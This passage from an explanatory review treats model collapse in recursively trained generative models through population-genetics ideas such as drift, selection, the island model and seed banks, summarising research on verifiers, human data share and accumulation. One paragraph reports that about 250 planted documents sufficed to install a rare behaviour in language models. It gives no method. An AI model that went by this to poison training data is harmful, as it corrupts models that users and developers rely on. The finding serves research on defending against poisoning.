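With a million documents, one new error per document and a 10% penalty per error, about 45 documents are free of errors. At a 5% penalty the expected number is 0.002, so there are almost certainly none. Doubling the penalty from 5% to 10% therefore multiplies the expected number of error-free documents by about 22,000, while doubling the number of documents only doubles it.

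Even 45 error-free documents can all disappear by chance over many generations. The best remaining documents then have one error each. Selection favours these, but it cannot remove an error that every document shares. In time, chance eliminates the one-error documents too, leaving only documents with at least two errors. Each such loss is one click of the ratchet. If different documents contain different errors, combining the correct parts of several documents could reverse the loss. Sex recombines genes in a similar way, and this benefit is one proposed explanation for why organisms reproduce sexually.

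Gilestro compares the ratchet to the irreversible losses in model collapse. In the exact simulation, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovered the items it had lost. But Gilestro states that the simulation does not include the ratchet's mutational mechanism, the gradual build-up of errors. Nobody appears to have tested that mechanism in generative models. A test would need long documents with many checkable statements, a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents, and a count of errors in the best document of each generation.

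### One round of verification

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a single round of filtering. In their theory, a model labels examples with one of two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier accepts correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. They prove that a simple classifier trained on unlimited accepted data becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

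1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. At this point, exactly half the accepted labels are wrong. In terms of s, the limit is 1/(2 − s), which is 50% without a filter, 56% for a filter that removes 20% of errors and 100% for a perfect one.

The classifier can tolerate far more errors than mutation-selection balance allows, because it learns the pattern that fits most of the labels instead of copying its data. With enough data, it can recover the right pattern even when 40% of the labels are wrong. Facts benefit only if they follow a pattern. A model can learn a spelling rule despite many misspelled examples, but it can't work out one composer's year of birth from patterns in other composers' lives.

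Averaging also helps less when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) analyse learners whose earlier models label a share of each new batch, while the rest is labelled correctly. Once the models label more than half, a learner that always picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can stop improving, even on a task as simple as finding a cut-off point on a line. Its old mistakes return as labels and outnumber the correct labels for those examples. They also prove that other algorithms can still learn the correct rule at any level of contamination, given unlimited computing time.

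Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to predict eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its predictions were correct to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the one it ranked highest was correct for only 19.2%. The model therefore often generated a correct answer without ranking it first, so an outside verifier could improve the selection.

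They then trained new transformers on up to ten million of the first one's answers. Without verification, the new model did worse than the old one despite having 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy almost doubled. They also tried verifiers that accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. For the new model to match the old one, the verifier had to reject about 46% of wrong answers, which corresponds to a theoretical limit of 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the old model's error rate, but that model's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of almost 80%.

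Mutation-selection balance does not fit these results well either. If 80% of answers are wrong and filtering out 46% of them just keeps accuracy steady, then u = sq implies that copying turns about 37% of correct answers into wrong ones. But a model trained only on correct answers still got about 60% wrong, so no single error rate fits both results. One likely reason is that many wrong answers were nearly right, since the original model was within 2% for 66.9% of matrices. A successor can still learn something from such answers, but the simple balance counts every error as a complete loss.

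A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues tested this on news summaries written by Llama-2, an open language model, using the newer Llama-3 to choose which summaries to keep. Llama-3 wrote better summaries by their measure, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, but its choices were hardly better than random ones. Letting Llama-2 choose among its own summaries worked better. φ and ψ, which they extended to graded scores, predicted this ranking. A developer could therefore estimate φ and ψ on a small sample with known answers before paying for training.

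### Repeated verification and biased verifiers

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds of filtering and refitting. The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights and accepts a sample if it is close enough to what those weights predict. If the model's weights are to one side of the verifier's, the filter rejects more samples on that side, and the refitted model is closer to the verifier.

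They prove that each round shrinks the expected distance between the model's weights and the verifier's by a constant factor, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the model converges to the verifier's weights. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change which weights the model converges to. Without a verifier, the model changes only by drift.

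This explains how a biased verifier can help at first and do harm later. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and the model starts at −3. If each round halves the model's distance from that estimate, the model moves to −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, approaching 1. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then rises toward 1. A model that started at 5 would improve in every round, but its error would never fall below 1. A model that started at 0.2 would get worse in every round.

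In simulations with 60 rounds, the model converged to a biased verifier's weights rather than the true ones. Yi and colleagues then tested an image generator that started with only 500 real handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's drawings of each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator had a Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 real digits. Without verification the images degraded severely, and with verifiers trained on fewer real digits, image quality leveled off early or declined.

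The verifier thus passed on much of what it had learned from real images, but training on those images directly worked better. Verification makes more sense where people can judge outputs more easily than they can produce examples. The verifier also did not protect variety. Yi and colleagues selected drawings separately for each digit to keep the easiest digits from dominating, but they report that the verifier still rejected too many drawings of the kinds that were harder to generate. A rare style of handwriting could therefore disappear even while the overall score improved.

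Their language test is weaker evidence about collapse. A model with 135 million weights wrote news summaries for 15 rounds, and in each round a filter kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written references. Performance rose and then levelled off with the filter, but without it performance fluctuated around its starting value, so there was no collapse for the filter to prevent. The filter also relied on these references, which a verifier of new text would not have.

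*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance first improved and then declined when a reward model filtered the data and the number of samples stayed constant. Increasing the number each round usually made improvement smoother, although some of these runs also declined after very extensive training. In Yi and colleagues' theory, a constant sample size leaves some permanent noise, but the pull towards the verifier keeps it bounded. The later decline therefore suggests a biased reward model or a training effect that their regression model leaves out.

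For facts, a biased verifier can reverse selection. Suppose a verifier accepts a popular misconception 95% of the time and the correct but less familiar statement 90% of the time. Each generation multiplies the odds of the correct statement by 0.947. Its share falls from 90% to 38% after 50 generations and to 4% after 100, even if the model never makes a copying error.

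## Fresh and retained human data

Human-made data pulls a model towards the original distribution, whereas a verifier can only pull it towards outputs the verifier accepts. Mathematically, fresh human samples act like the pseudo-counts of a smoothing learner, except that they come from a source that still contains the knowledge the model is losing. A developer can add new human samples in every generation, keep the old ones in the training set, or both.

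### The island model

Sewall Wright modelled a small island population that receives a few migrants each generation from a large mainland, where allele frequencies do not change. In model training, the mainland corresponds to human writing, the migrants to m fresh human samples, and the island to the n samples made by the previous model.

Drift removes H/n of the heterozygosity in each generation. If m is much smaller than n, a random pair from the new training set includes a human sample with probability of about 2m/n. Such a pair differs, on average, with probability H*, the heterozygosity of the human data. Immigration therefore adds (2m/n)(H* − H), and the two forces balance when

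H/n = (2m/n)(H* − H), which gives H = H* · 2m/(2m + 1).

The sample size n cancels, as it does with pseudo-counts, so one human sample per generation keeps two thirds of the original heterozygosity, and ten keep 95%. Gilestro derived the exact formula for any m and n, and simulations matched it to within 0.5%. In a test with 1,000 items and 200 inherited samples, ten human samples, about 5% of the total, kept 95% of the heterozygosity. A larger dataset would need a smaller human share to keep the same proportion.

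Conservation geneticists have a rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one. Each migrant brings two gene copies, so this corresponds to m = 2, which keeps 80%. Gilestro points out that this rule also specifies a number of migrants rather than a fraction of the population.

The missing share, 1/(2m + 1), is exactly what a single dataset of 2m + 1 human samples would lack. A loop that receives ten fresh samples per generation therefore eventually estimates each item's frequency about as precisely as a model trained once on 21 human samples. Reaching that level takes on the order of n/(2m + 1) generations, or about 48,000 with a million samples and m = 10. Over any realistic number of generations, a developer who tracked only heterozygosity would see little change with or without the human data.

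The cancellation also requires the model outputs to be independent. If they are correlated, drift removes H/nₑ, where nₑ is the effective size, and 2m in the formula becomes 2m·nₑ/n. If a billion outputs come in groups of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, nₑ is about n/900. Keeping 95% of the heterozygosity would then take about 9,000 human samples per generation instead of ten.

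### How many samples a rare item needs

An item with frequency p arrives in the fresh data mp times per generation on average. Each arriving copy starts a line of descent, and most lines soon end. For a rare item in a large dataset, the long-run chance that no line is alive is about

(1 + n/(2m))^(−2mp).

The table applies this to an item with a frequency of one in 10,000 and a million inherited samples.

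| Fresh human samples per generation | Heterozygosity kept | Chance that the fresh samples contain the item | Share of generations without the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 10% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | under 0.1% |

With ten fresh samples, the item's average frequency is still correct, at 100 copies per million. But the item is present in only about 2% of generations, and it averages roughly 4,700 copies per million in those generations. Almost every model in the chain would therefore either lack the item or produce it far too often.

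To keep an item with frequency p, a developer needs m to be at least about 1/p. Gilestro treats 1/p as a lower limit because a single copy can enter the training set and still be missing from the next model's output. Judging by the table, 1/p is usually enough to keep the item present, but its frequency would be off by about 71%. The typical relative error is 1/√(2mp), so ten times as many samples would reduce it to 22%. Since p differs between items, no single value of m is safe for all of them, and the developer has to decide which items are too rare to justify the samples needed to keep them.

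Gilestro links this rule to a finding about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set. About 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on twenty times as much text. This is good evidence that whether a network can learn something rare depends on the number of copies it sees. However, those models trained only once, so the finding does not show whether the behaviour would survive in their successors.

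### What one outside sample can do

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) presents a version of the count rule for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the urn. Without outside data or a prior, retraining these models leads to collapse. Adding one sample per generation from the true distribution can prevent it, even when the number of model-generated samples grows without limit.

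They show that the model's parameters keep wandering but settle into a stable pattern. Without a prior, the long-run probability density of a set of parameters is proportional to

exp(−2mD),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With m = 1, a model that is half a nat from the truth is still 37% as likely as a perfect one. The chain avoids collapse, but most of its models can be poor.

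When m is large, the formula implies an average divergence of about d/(4m) for a model with d parameters. Keeping a model with 1,000 parameters within 0.1 nats of the truth would therefore take about 2,500 fresh samples per generation. That requirement does not depend on n either, but it grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

One example from Jangjoo and colleagues is a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events and has a single parameter, its mean. Without outside data, the estimated mean falls to zero, even with the prior they chose. With one outside sample per generation and a true mean of 1, the estimate settles into a pattern with a relative error of 71%, the same as for a rare item when m = 1/p. They caution that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. They also find that how well outside data protects against this loss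 depends on the details of the model.

### When the human share matters

The count rule works because drift weakens as the dataset grows. Filtering stays just as strong, so a fixed number of human samples protects less against it in a larger dataset.

Let g be the human share of the training set, m/(n + m). Suppose a filter removes a share s of a rare item's copies from the model-made part and leaves the human part alone. If the item's true frequency is p* and its current frequency is p, the next training set contains it with frequency

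(1 − g)(1 − s)p + g·p*.

Setting this equal to p gives the frequency at which the item settles:

p = p* · g/(g + s − gs),

which is close to g/(g + s) of the true frequency when either g or s is small.

| Human share of the training set | Share of true frequency kept, filter removes 1% | Share of true frequency kept, filter removes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 83% |

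If ten samples in a million are human, the human share g is about 0.00001. That would preserve 95% of the heterozygosity under drift alone, but a filter that removed 0.1% of an item's copies would still reduce the item to about 1% of its true frequency.

The count still affects whether the item is present at all. When s is much larger than g, the training set contains about mp*/s copies on average, regardless of n. With mp* = 1 and s = 0.2, that is five copies. The number of surviving copies therefore depends on the human count, while the share determines whether the item has roughly the right frequency. A model that learns an item from five copies among a billion samples may still almost never produce it.

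The same formula applies to copying errors. If each generation turns a fraction u of correct statements into false ones, the correct share of the training set settles near g/(g + u). With 10% human data, all of it correct, and a 1% error rate, about 92% of statements would be correct.

### Thresholds for the human share

Under drift, more human data improves the outcome gradually, and Gilestro stresses that no threshold separates a collapsing chain from a safe one, but sharpening can create one. Suppose two variants are equally common in human writing and each model samples at a temperature of 0.8, which multiplies the log-odds by 1.25. Sampling then multiplies a small imbalance by 1.25, and mixing in a share g of human data multiplies it by 1 − g. The variants return to equality only if 1.25(1 − g) is below 1, so the human share must exceed 20%. At 10%, the balance is unstable, and one variant,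 determined by chance, settles at about 88% and the other at about 12%.

Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved a stability condition in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (2023). Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* as requiring that the first model approximate the data well enough and that the proportion of real data be large enough. According to Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, the analysis assumes that most of the training data is real in every generation.

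This is compatible with Jangjoo and colleagues' single-sample result, which concerns avoiding total collapse. A chain can avoid collapse and still end up far from the truth. Bertrand and colleagues asked when retraining stays close to a good starting model. Their condition also has to cover learners that amplify their own errors, and for those learners, a fixed count gives less protection as n grows.

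Gilestro's results with trained networks support this reading. The image autoencoder needed about 10% real data to keep all thirty kinds of digit, compared with about 5% for the exact copying model, a difference Gilestro attributes to the autoencoder's sharpening. Shumailov and colleagues also reported only minor degradation when they retained 10% of the original data. Neither experiment varied the size of the dataset enough to show whether the proportion of real data or the number of real samples matters.

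### Why a biased source limits larger datasets

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached an apparently alarming conclusion: even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They study linear regression on a mixture of true labels and labels from a second source that differs from the truth. As the number of samples grows far beyond the number of parameters, the ordinary errors vanish but an extra term remains. It is approximately

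(synthetic share)² × (average squared gap between synthetic and true labels).

The learner in effect averages the two sources, so a synthetic share of 1% shifts its answers by 1% of the gap between them. The resulting squared error is one ten-thousandth of the squared gap, compared with a quarter at a synthetic share of 50%. Collecting more data in the same proportions cannot remove this error, which is why the collapse is called strong, but at a share of 1% it could be too small to notice.

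This result depends on the share of human data because the gap is systematic. It covers one round of training and does not include drift across generations. If every generation added the same bias b to what it had learned, the total bias would build up to b(1 − g)/g, where g is the share of human data. With 10% human data, the total would be nine times b.

Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models generally degrade more when the human and model-generated data differ substantially. Once a model has more parameters than training samples, making it larger can reduce the damage but not eliminate it. They derived these results from a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained, then tested the predictions on image networks and GPT-2 models.

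Results from large-scale pretraining are more favourable. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on synthetic data does not necessarily worsen validation performance. Most of the benefits came from rephrased web text, while synthetic textbooks often made models worse even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. This is roughly what we would expect from the regression result if rephrased pages stay closer to human writing than synthetic textbooks do. These findings do not rule out strong model collapse, because a small remaining error would be hard to detect at the sizes tested.

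### Measuring count against share

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of the number of real examples and their share of the training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, on human-labelled examples of instruction-following, generated 100,000 answers with it and kept the 55,000 that were short enough. Then they fine-tuned the model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples and measured its loss on unseen real ones, a penalty that grows as the model assigns the real text a lower probability.

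The number of real examples, transformed to reflect the usual decline in sampling error, explained 59% of the variation in loss. The logarithm of the share of examples that were real explained 34%. Each explained some variation that the other did not. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because Kazdan and colleagues chose to use the logarithm of the share after looking at the data.

With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones reduced the loss. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always increased it, and a purely real dataset could outperform a mixture with ten times as many real examples. Drift theory would not predict this last result, because if the synthetic examples were unbiased, ten times as much real data should have outweighed some extra noise. The synthetic examples were probably biased in a consistent way, in which case their share of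 the data would matter even in a single round.

Gilestro argues that the count rule explains why the number of real samples predicts collapse better than their proportion. Kazdan and colleagues' figures are consistent with a larger role for the count, but their experiment had only one generation, where the count also matters because more real examples reduce sampling error. To test the island model, someone would need to run a long chain of generations, holding m fixed and varying n.

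### Reusing the same human data

So far, each generation has received new human samples. It is cheaper to keep N original samples and add them to every training set. In the copying model, the kept samples act as the mainland. If model-made samples greatly outnumber them, drift eventually adds a variance of about p(1 − p)/(2N) to the p(1 − p)/N already in the kept samples. The total, 1.5p(1 − p)/N, is what N/3 fresh samples per generation would give. Keeping 30,000 samples therefore works about as well against drift as buying 10,000 new ones every generation.

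An item missing from the retained human data stays lost, whereas fresh data will eventually contain it. Retained data also lacks facts that people learned after it was collected.

In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this arrangement for a simple next-word predictor and conclude that the amount of synthetic data should be considerably smaller than the amount of original data. The calculation above is less strict, because the error stays bounded however many unbiased synthetic samples the developer adds. Their recommendation is still sensible for real networks, because a large share of human data also limits systematic errors. But many web pages are not reliably labeled as human text or model output, so developers cannot set that share precisely.

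### Accumulated data as a seed bank

Many plants leave seeds that lie dormant in the soil for years. This seed bank slows drift because an allele lost from the living plants can return when an old seed germinates. Accumulated training data works in a similar way. Each generation of models trains on all the data so far and adds n new outputs to the pool, so the text doesn't need to be labeled as human or model-made.

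Call the original human dataset batch 1. When batch k joins the pool, it makes up 1/k of the total. The sampling error in its item frequencies has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and because variance scales with the square of the weight, the batch changes the pool's frequency by a variance of about

p(1 − p)/(nk²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6, or about 1.645. The final variance is therefore at most about 1.645·p(1 − p)/n, which is 64% more than the first model's variance. This limit holds even though the human share, 1/k, falls toward zero.

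Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression. After ten generations, the test error is ten times the first model's under replacement but only 1.55 times under accumulation. They also considered replacing the old data with a synthetic dataset that grows as fast as the accumulated pool. This lowers the error, but less than keeping the old samples does. The error is then the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches 2.9 after ten generations and grows without limit.

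If a developer discards old data, dataset size must grow slightly faster than linearly with the generation number to keep this kind of error bounded. Xu and colleagues prove a more general version and find that a biased estimation method requires even faster growth.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the 1.645 limit to a large family of statistical models. Barzilai and Shamir point out that the extension fixes the number of generations and then lets the dataset grow, so it does not establish how large n must be for a long chain.

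For bell curves, Kazdan and colleagues calculated the final variance exactly. Each batch multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²), and the infinite product is

sin(π/√n)/(π/√n).

With 100 samples per generation, the chain permanently keeps 98.4% of its original variance. If each generation's data replaced the previous data, half of all such chains would lose more than 99% of their original variance within about 460 generations. The same product gives the fraction of heterozygosity kept, because each batch multiplies heterozygosity and variance by the same factor.

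Rare items benefit most from accumulation. A word with one copy in the original dataset has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations if each generation's data replaces the last. With accumulation, the original copy stays in the pool, and each new model may add more. After ten additions, the word has about a 5% chance of still having only that one copy in a pool eleven times the original size. Its frequency would then be one eleventh of what it was, but later models could still learn it.

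### Accumulation in trained networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on text, molecules and faces. For text, they started with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens, and trained new language models in each generation. Each model generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

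| Model and sampling temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulated | Generation 4, replaced | Generation 4, replaced with a growing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, T = 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, T = 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights, T = 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Accumulation lowered the loss slightly, partly because later models trained for longer on larger datasets. The growing synthetic dataset was a control for size, and the loss of models trained on it still rose. Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights for ten generations.

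These results are good evidence that accumulation prevents the rapid decline seen under replacement, but weaker evidence about rare knowledge, because average loss depends mostly on common words. The "real" data, TinyStories, also lacked most of the rare vocabulary that people use, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it at a kindergarten reading level. In addition, a quarter of the pool was still original data in generation four.

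Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional molecular structures. Over eight generations, its loss stayed roughly constant when synthetic data were added to the earlier data. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, most of the damage occurred in the first generation trained on them. Drift would have caused a steady decline, so the damage probably came from a bias in the learner that affected its first copy.

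The face generator, a variational autoencoder trained on CelebA (about 200,000 celebrity photographs), did less well. Under replacement, it ended up generating a single face. With accumulation, its error still rose, but much more slowly. Its faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave a real photograph to the model trained on accumulated data, and it could still reconstruct glasses and hats. The network therefore retained this knowledge, even though glasses and hats rarely appeared in the new faces it generated. Counting them in generated images alone would have overstated how much the model had forgotten. But later models learn from those images, so glasses and hats could keep getting rarer in the training pool.

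Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same accumulation experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a face generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error stopped increasing. Both conclusions are correct under their own definitions of collapse, but neither shows how many rare kinds of face survived.

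### Why accumulation only slows selection

Accumulating data in a growing pool stops drift but only slows selection, the systematic loss of an item. If a filter removes a share s of an item's copies from each new batch, batch k multiplies the item's frequency in the pool by 1 − s/k. The cumulative loss therefore depends on the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. Drift depends on the squares of these terms, which add up to a finite number.

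With s = 0.2, a rare item keeps 66% of its frequency after ten additions to the pool, compared with 11% after ten generations of replacement. It keeps 43% after 100 additions and 27% after 1,000. Researchers running a short experiment could easily mistake this slow decline for stability.

Kazdan and colleagues found a related effect with kernel density estimation, a method that places a small blurred bump on each training point. The blur widens the distribution in every generation, which geneticists would treat as mutation. They report that with the simplest default settings, the error can grow without limit even under accumulation, although very slowly. A better choice of bump width prevents this. Adding k batches with the same fixed blur increases the variance in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so the growth is slow.

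The missing glasses in the face generator's images would fit this pattern if the network produces minority features less often than they appear in its training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They also mention an experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues in which image quality fell quickly even though data accumulated. In that experiment, collapse seemed to occur only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the existing pool contained.

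Drift cannot easily explain that result. Because the pool triples each generation, each new batch is much larger than the last, and the sampling errors from all later batches would add only a third to the original variance. But the human share falls by two-thirds each generation, to 0.4% after five, so any consistent bias would quickly dominate. Real training sets can also grow by such unequal amounts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models used 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version, 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third.

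### Adding fresh data to a growing pool

On the real web, people keep writing while models add their own output. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a pool that receives both kinds of data in every generation, with a constant human share α among the new samples. They assume that the learner, given t batches of purely human data, would approach the truth with an error proportional to t^(−r). With contamination, the error shrinks at a rate of about

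t^(−min(r, α)).

The models therefore converge to the truth at any constant human share α, but convergence can be very slow if the share is small. When batch t arrives, an error already in the pool is multiplied by about 1 − α/t, because the human data in the batch doesn't contain that error. To halve the error, the pool must grow to four times its size if α = 0.5, and to about 1,000 times its size if α = 0.1.

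The theorem covers very general learners, but it assumes that they reproduce their training distribution more and more accurately as data grows. A filter or a low sampling temperature breaks this assumption. Rare items would then settle at about α/(α + s) of their true frequency, as in the island model, and the growing pool would only delay their decline to that level.

Wang and colleagues also consider human data from an unrepresentative source. If the bias never changes, the models converge to the biased distribution. If developers improve the sampling so that the bias fades, later models can recover, though slowly if the bias fades slowly. The island model similarly assumes a fixed mainland. Fresh samples from a few popular websites would restore the items on those sites but few others.

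### A fixed training budget

Training on the whole pool takes more compute as the pool grows. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which the pool keeps everything but each model trains on a random subset of constant size. They compared it with full accumulation and replacement in five settings, from bell curves to small language models. Under the compromise, error rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

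The copying model gives the same order. Suppose each generation draws n samples from the pool without replacement, trains on them and adds n outputs to the pool. Each batch of outputs then contains two sampling errors, one from choosing the subset and one from generating the outputs. The pool still dilutes both errors by 1/k, so their variances have a finite sum over all generations. Including the latest model's subset error, the variance of an item's frequency approaches about 2.9 times that of the first model, compared with 1.6 times for full accumulation.

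Many models can miss a rare item that the pool still contains. If a training subset is expected to contain one copy of the item, the chance that it contains none is at least 37%. The loss is reversible because the next subset may include the item, just as a plant can reappear from buried seed, but this does not help someone using a model that missed it. A developer could make original or rare material more likely to be selected, which requires deciding which human data to favour.

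### When accumulation fails suddenly

Barzilai and Shamir asked how far the guarantees for accumulation extend when models are trained by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the model that gives the training data the highest probability. Their positive theorem requires that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the model's probabilities. If n also grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations, all the models stay close to the truth with high probability, even as the human share of the data approaches zero.

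They also constructed cases in which the first model is excellent and the second is bad. In one, the true data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The available models can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, including on an extremely narrow spike whose width depends on how much probability the model puts there.

The first model mistakenly gives the outer region a probability of about 1/(4n). When it generates n samples, there is roughly a 22% chance that at least one lands there. The next training set still contains all the original data, but one false sample outweighs it, because the next learner can raise the likelihood enormously by putting a spike on that sample. Making the spike narrow enough requires moving a substantial amount of probability away from the true range.

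In genetic terms, the false sample is a mutation with a huge selective advantage, and the learner's fitting rule selects for it. The 1.645 limit does not apply because the learner no longer weights samples equally.

That construction requires a different family of models for each sample size. In a second construction, a single family fails at every sample size n. The number of generations before it fails can grow as slowly as log log n, in which case more data barely delays the failure.

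Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial and think such failures are unlikely unless the model's probabilities change abruptly. They believe that neural networks satisfy their assumptions at least approximately, especially when standard techniques keep the weights small. This belief seems plausible for common patterns but less certain for rare facts, since a large network can memorise a single unusual example. The positive theorem also assumes that each model samples from exactly the distribution it learned, so it does not cover pipelines that filter their outputs or sample at a low temperature.

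## Many models, separate lineages and merging

A line of models can regain a lost item from fresh or stored human data, or from another line that still has it. Geneticists call a population subdivided when it consists of groups that breed mostly among themselves. Because drift is random, these groups tend to lose different alleles, and separately trained lines of models should likewise tend to lose different items.

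### What separate lineages keep

An item with one expected copy per dataset has a 16% chance of lasting ten generations of full replacement in a single lineage. With ten independent lineages of the same size, there is an 82% chance that at least one still has it.

But those ten lineages use ten times as many samples in total. If they share the original number, each has only a tenth of a copy on average, and the chance that any of them still has the item falls back to 16%. While an item is rare, its copies hardly affect each other's chances of survival, so it makes no difference whether they are in one dataset or ten. The gain for rare items comes entirely from the larger total, so a single dataset ten times the size would work just as well.

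Splitting models into separate lineages does protect alternatives among common items. Suppose a word has two spellings with shares of 60% and 40%. Drift eventually leaves each lineage with one spelling, but ten isolated lineages have only a 0.6% chance of all ending up with the same one. Two random samples from the whole group come from different lineages 90% of the time, so on average the group permanently keeps 90% of its original heterozygosity.

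This advantage takes many generations to appear when datasets are large. With an effective size of a million, an undivided lineage would also keep 90% for about 105,000 generations. Division also gives little protection against selection that acts on every lineage. If all ten sample from large datasets at a temperature of 0.8, the less common spelling disappears from all of them. Anyone who uses only one of the models gets only what that model has kept.

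The lineages must also lose items independently. Gilestro gives a formula for the share of rare items that at least one of N models holds:

ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ),

where q is the chance that a given model holds an item and ρ is the correlation between models. With ten models and q = 16%, the result is 82% for independent models but 49% for a correlation of 0.5. Models that descend from the same foundation model could be more correlated than that, since they all lack whatever their ancestor lacked.

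### Models that train on each other's output

Few lineages are isolated in practice, because the outputs of many models mix on the web. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied how this mixing affects models with different training data. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on the same public collection of books. One copy also trained on science questions and the other on school mathematics problems. In each later round, both copies trained on 12,500 examples drawn from their original data, their pooled outputs, or a mixture of both.

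The table shows the loss of Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion weights before and after 15 rounds. Lower is better.

| Model and test | Start | Original data only | Half model output | Model output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

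When half the training data was model output, each model got much better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. Vu and colleagues found similar results with three models and with two larger models.

Their theory explains how this can happen in linear regression. If a model's original data cover only some of the inputs, it cannot estimate the weights of the others. Repeated exchange can remove this error from every model, even though none of them trains on another's private data, but only if their data together cover all the inputs.

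The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues compared the meaning of their answers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors representing two answers' meanings point in the same direction. When half the training data was model output, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. Without exchange, it fell slightly on both. On the public books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with exchange and to 0.59 without, so most of that increase probably came from the shared books. Some of the convergence is harmless, because two models that learn to solve the same problem will give similar answers.

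Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, calculated how much difference can remain between models. They measure diversity as the variance of the models' average outputs. If exchange is symmetric and each model reproduces the average of its training data, the long-run diversity is at most

(diversity of the models' human data)/(1 + λμ)²,

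where λ is the weight of model-made data relative to human data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. It is zero if the network splits into separate groups and one if every model draws equally on all of them.

When human and model-made data have equal weight, a fully connected network keeps at most a quarter of the original diversity. When model-made data has nine times the weight of human data, the network keeps at most 1%. Weak connections between groups preserve more diversity, with a limit of 83% at μ = 0.1 and equal weights.

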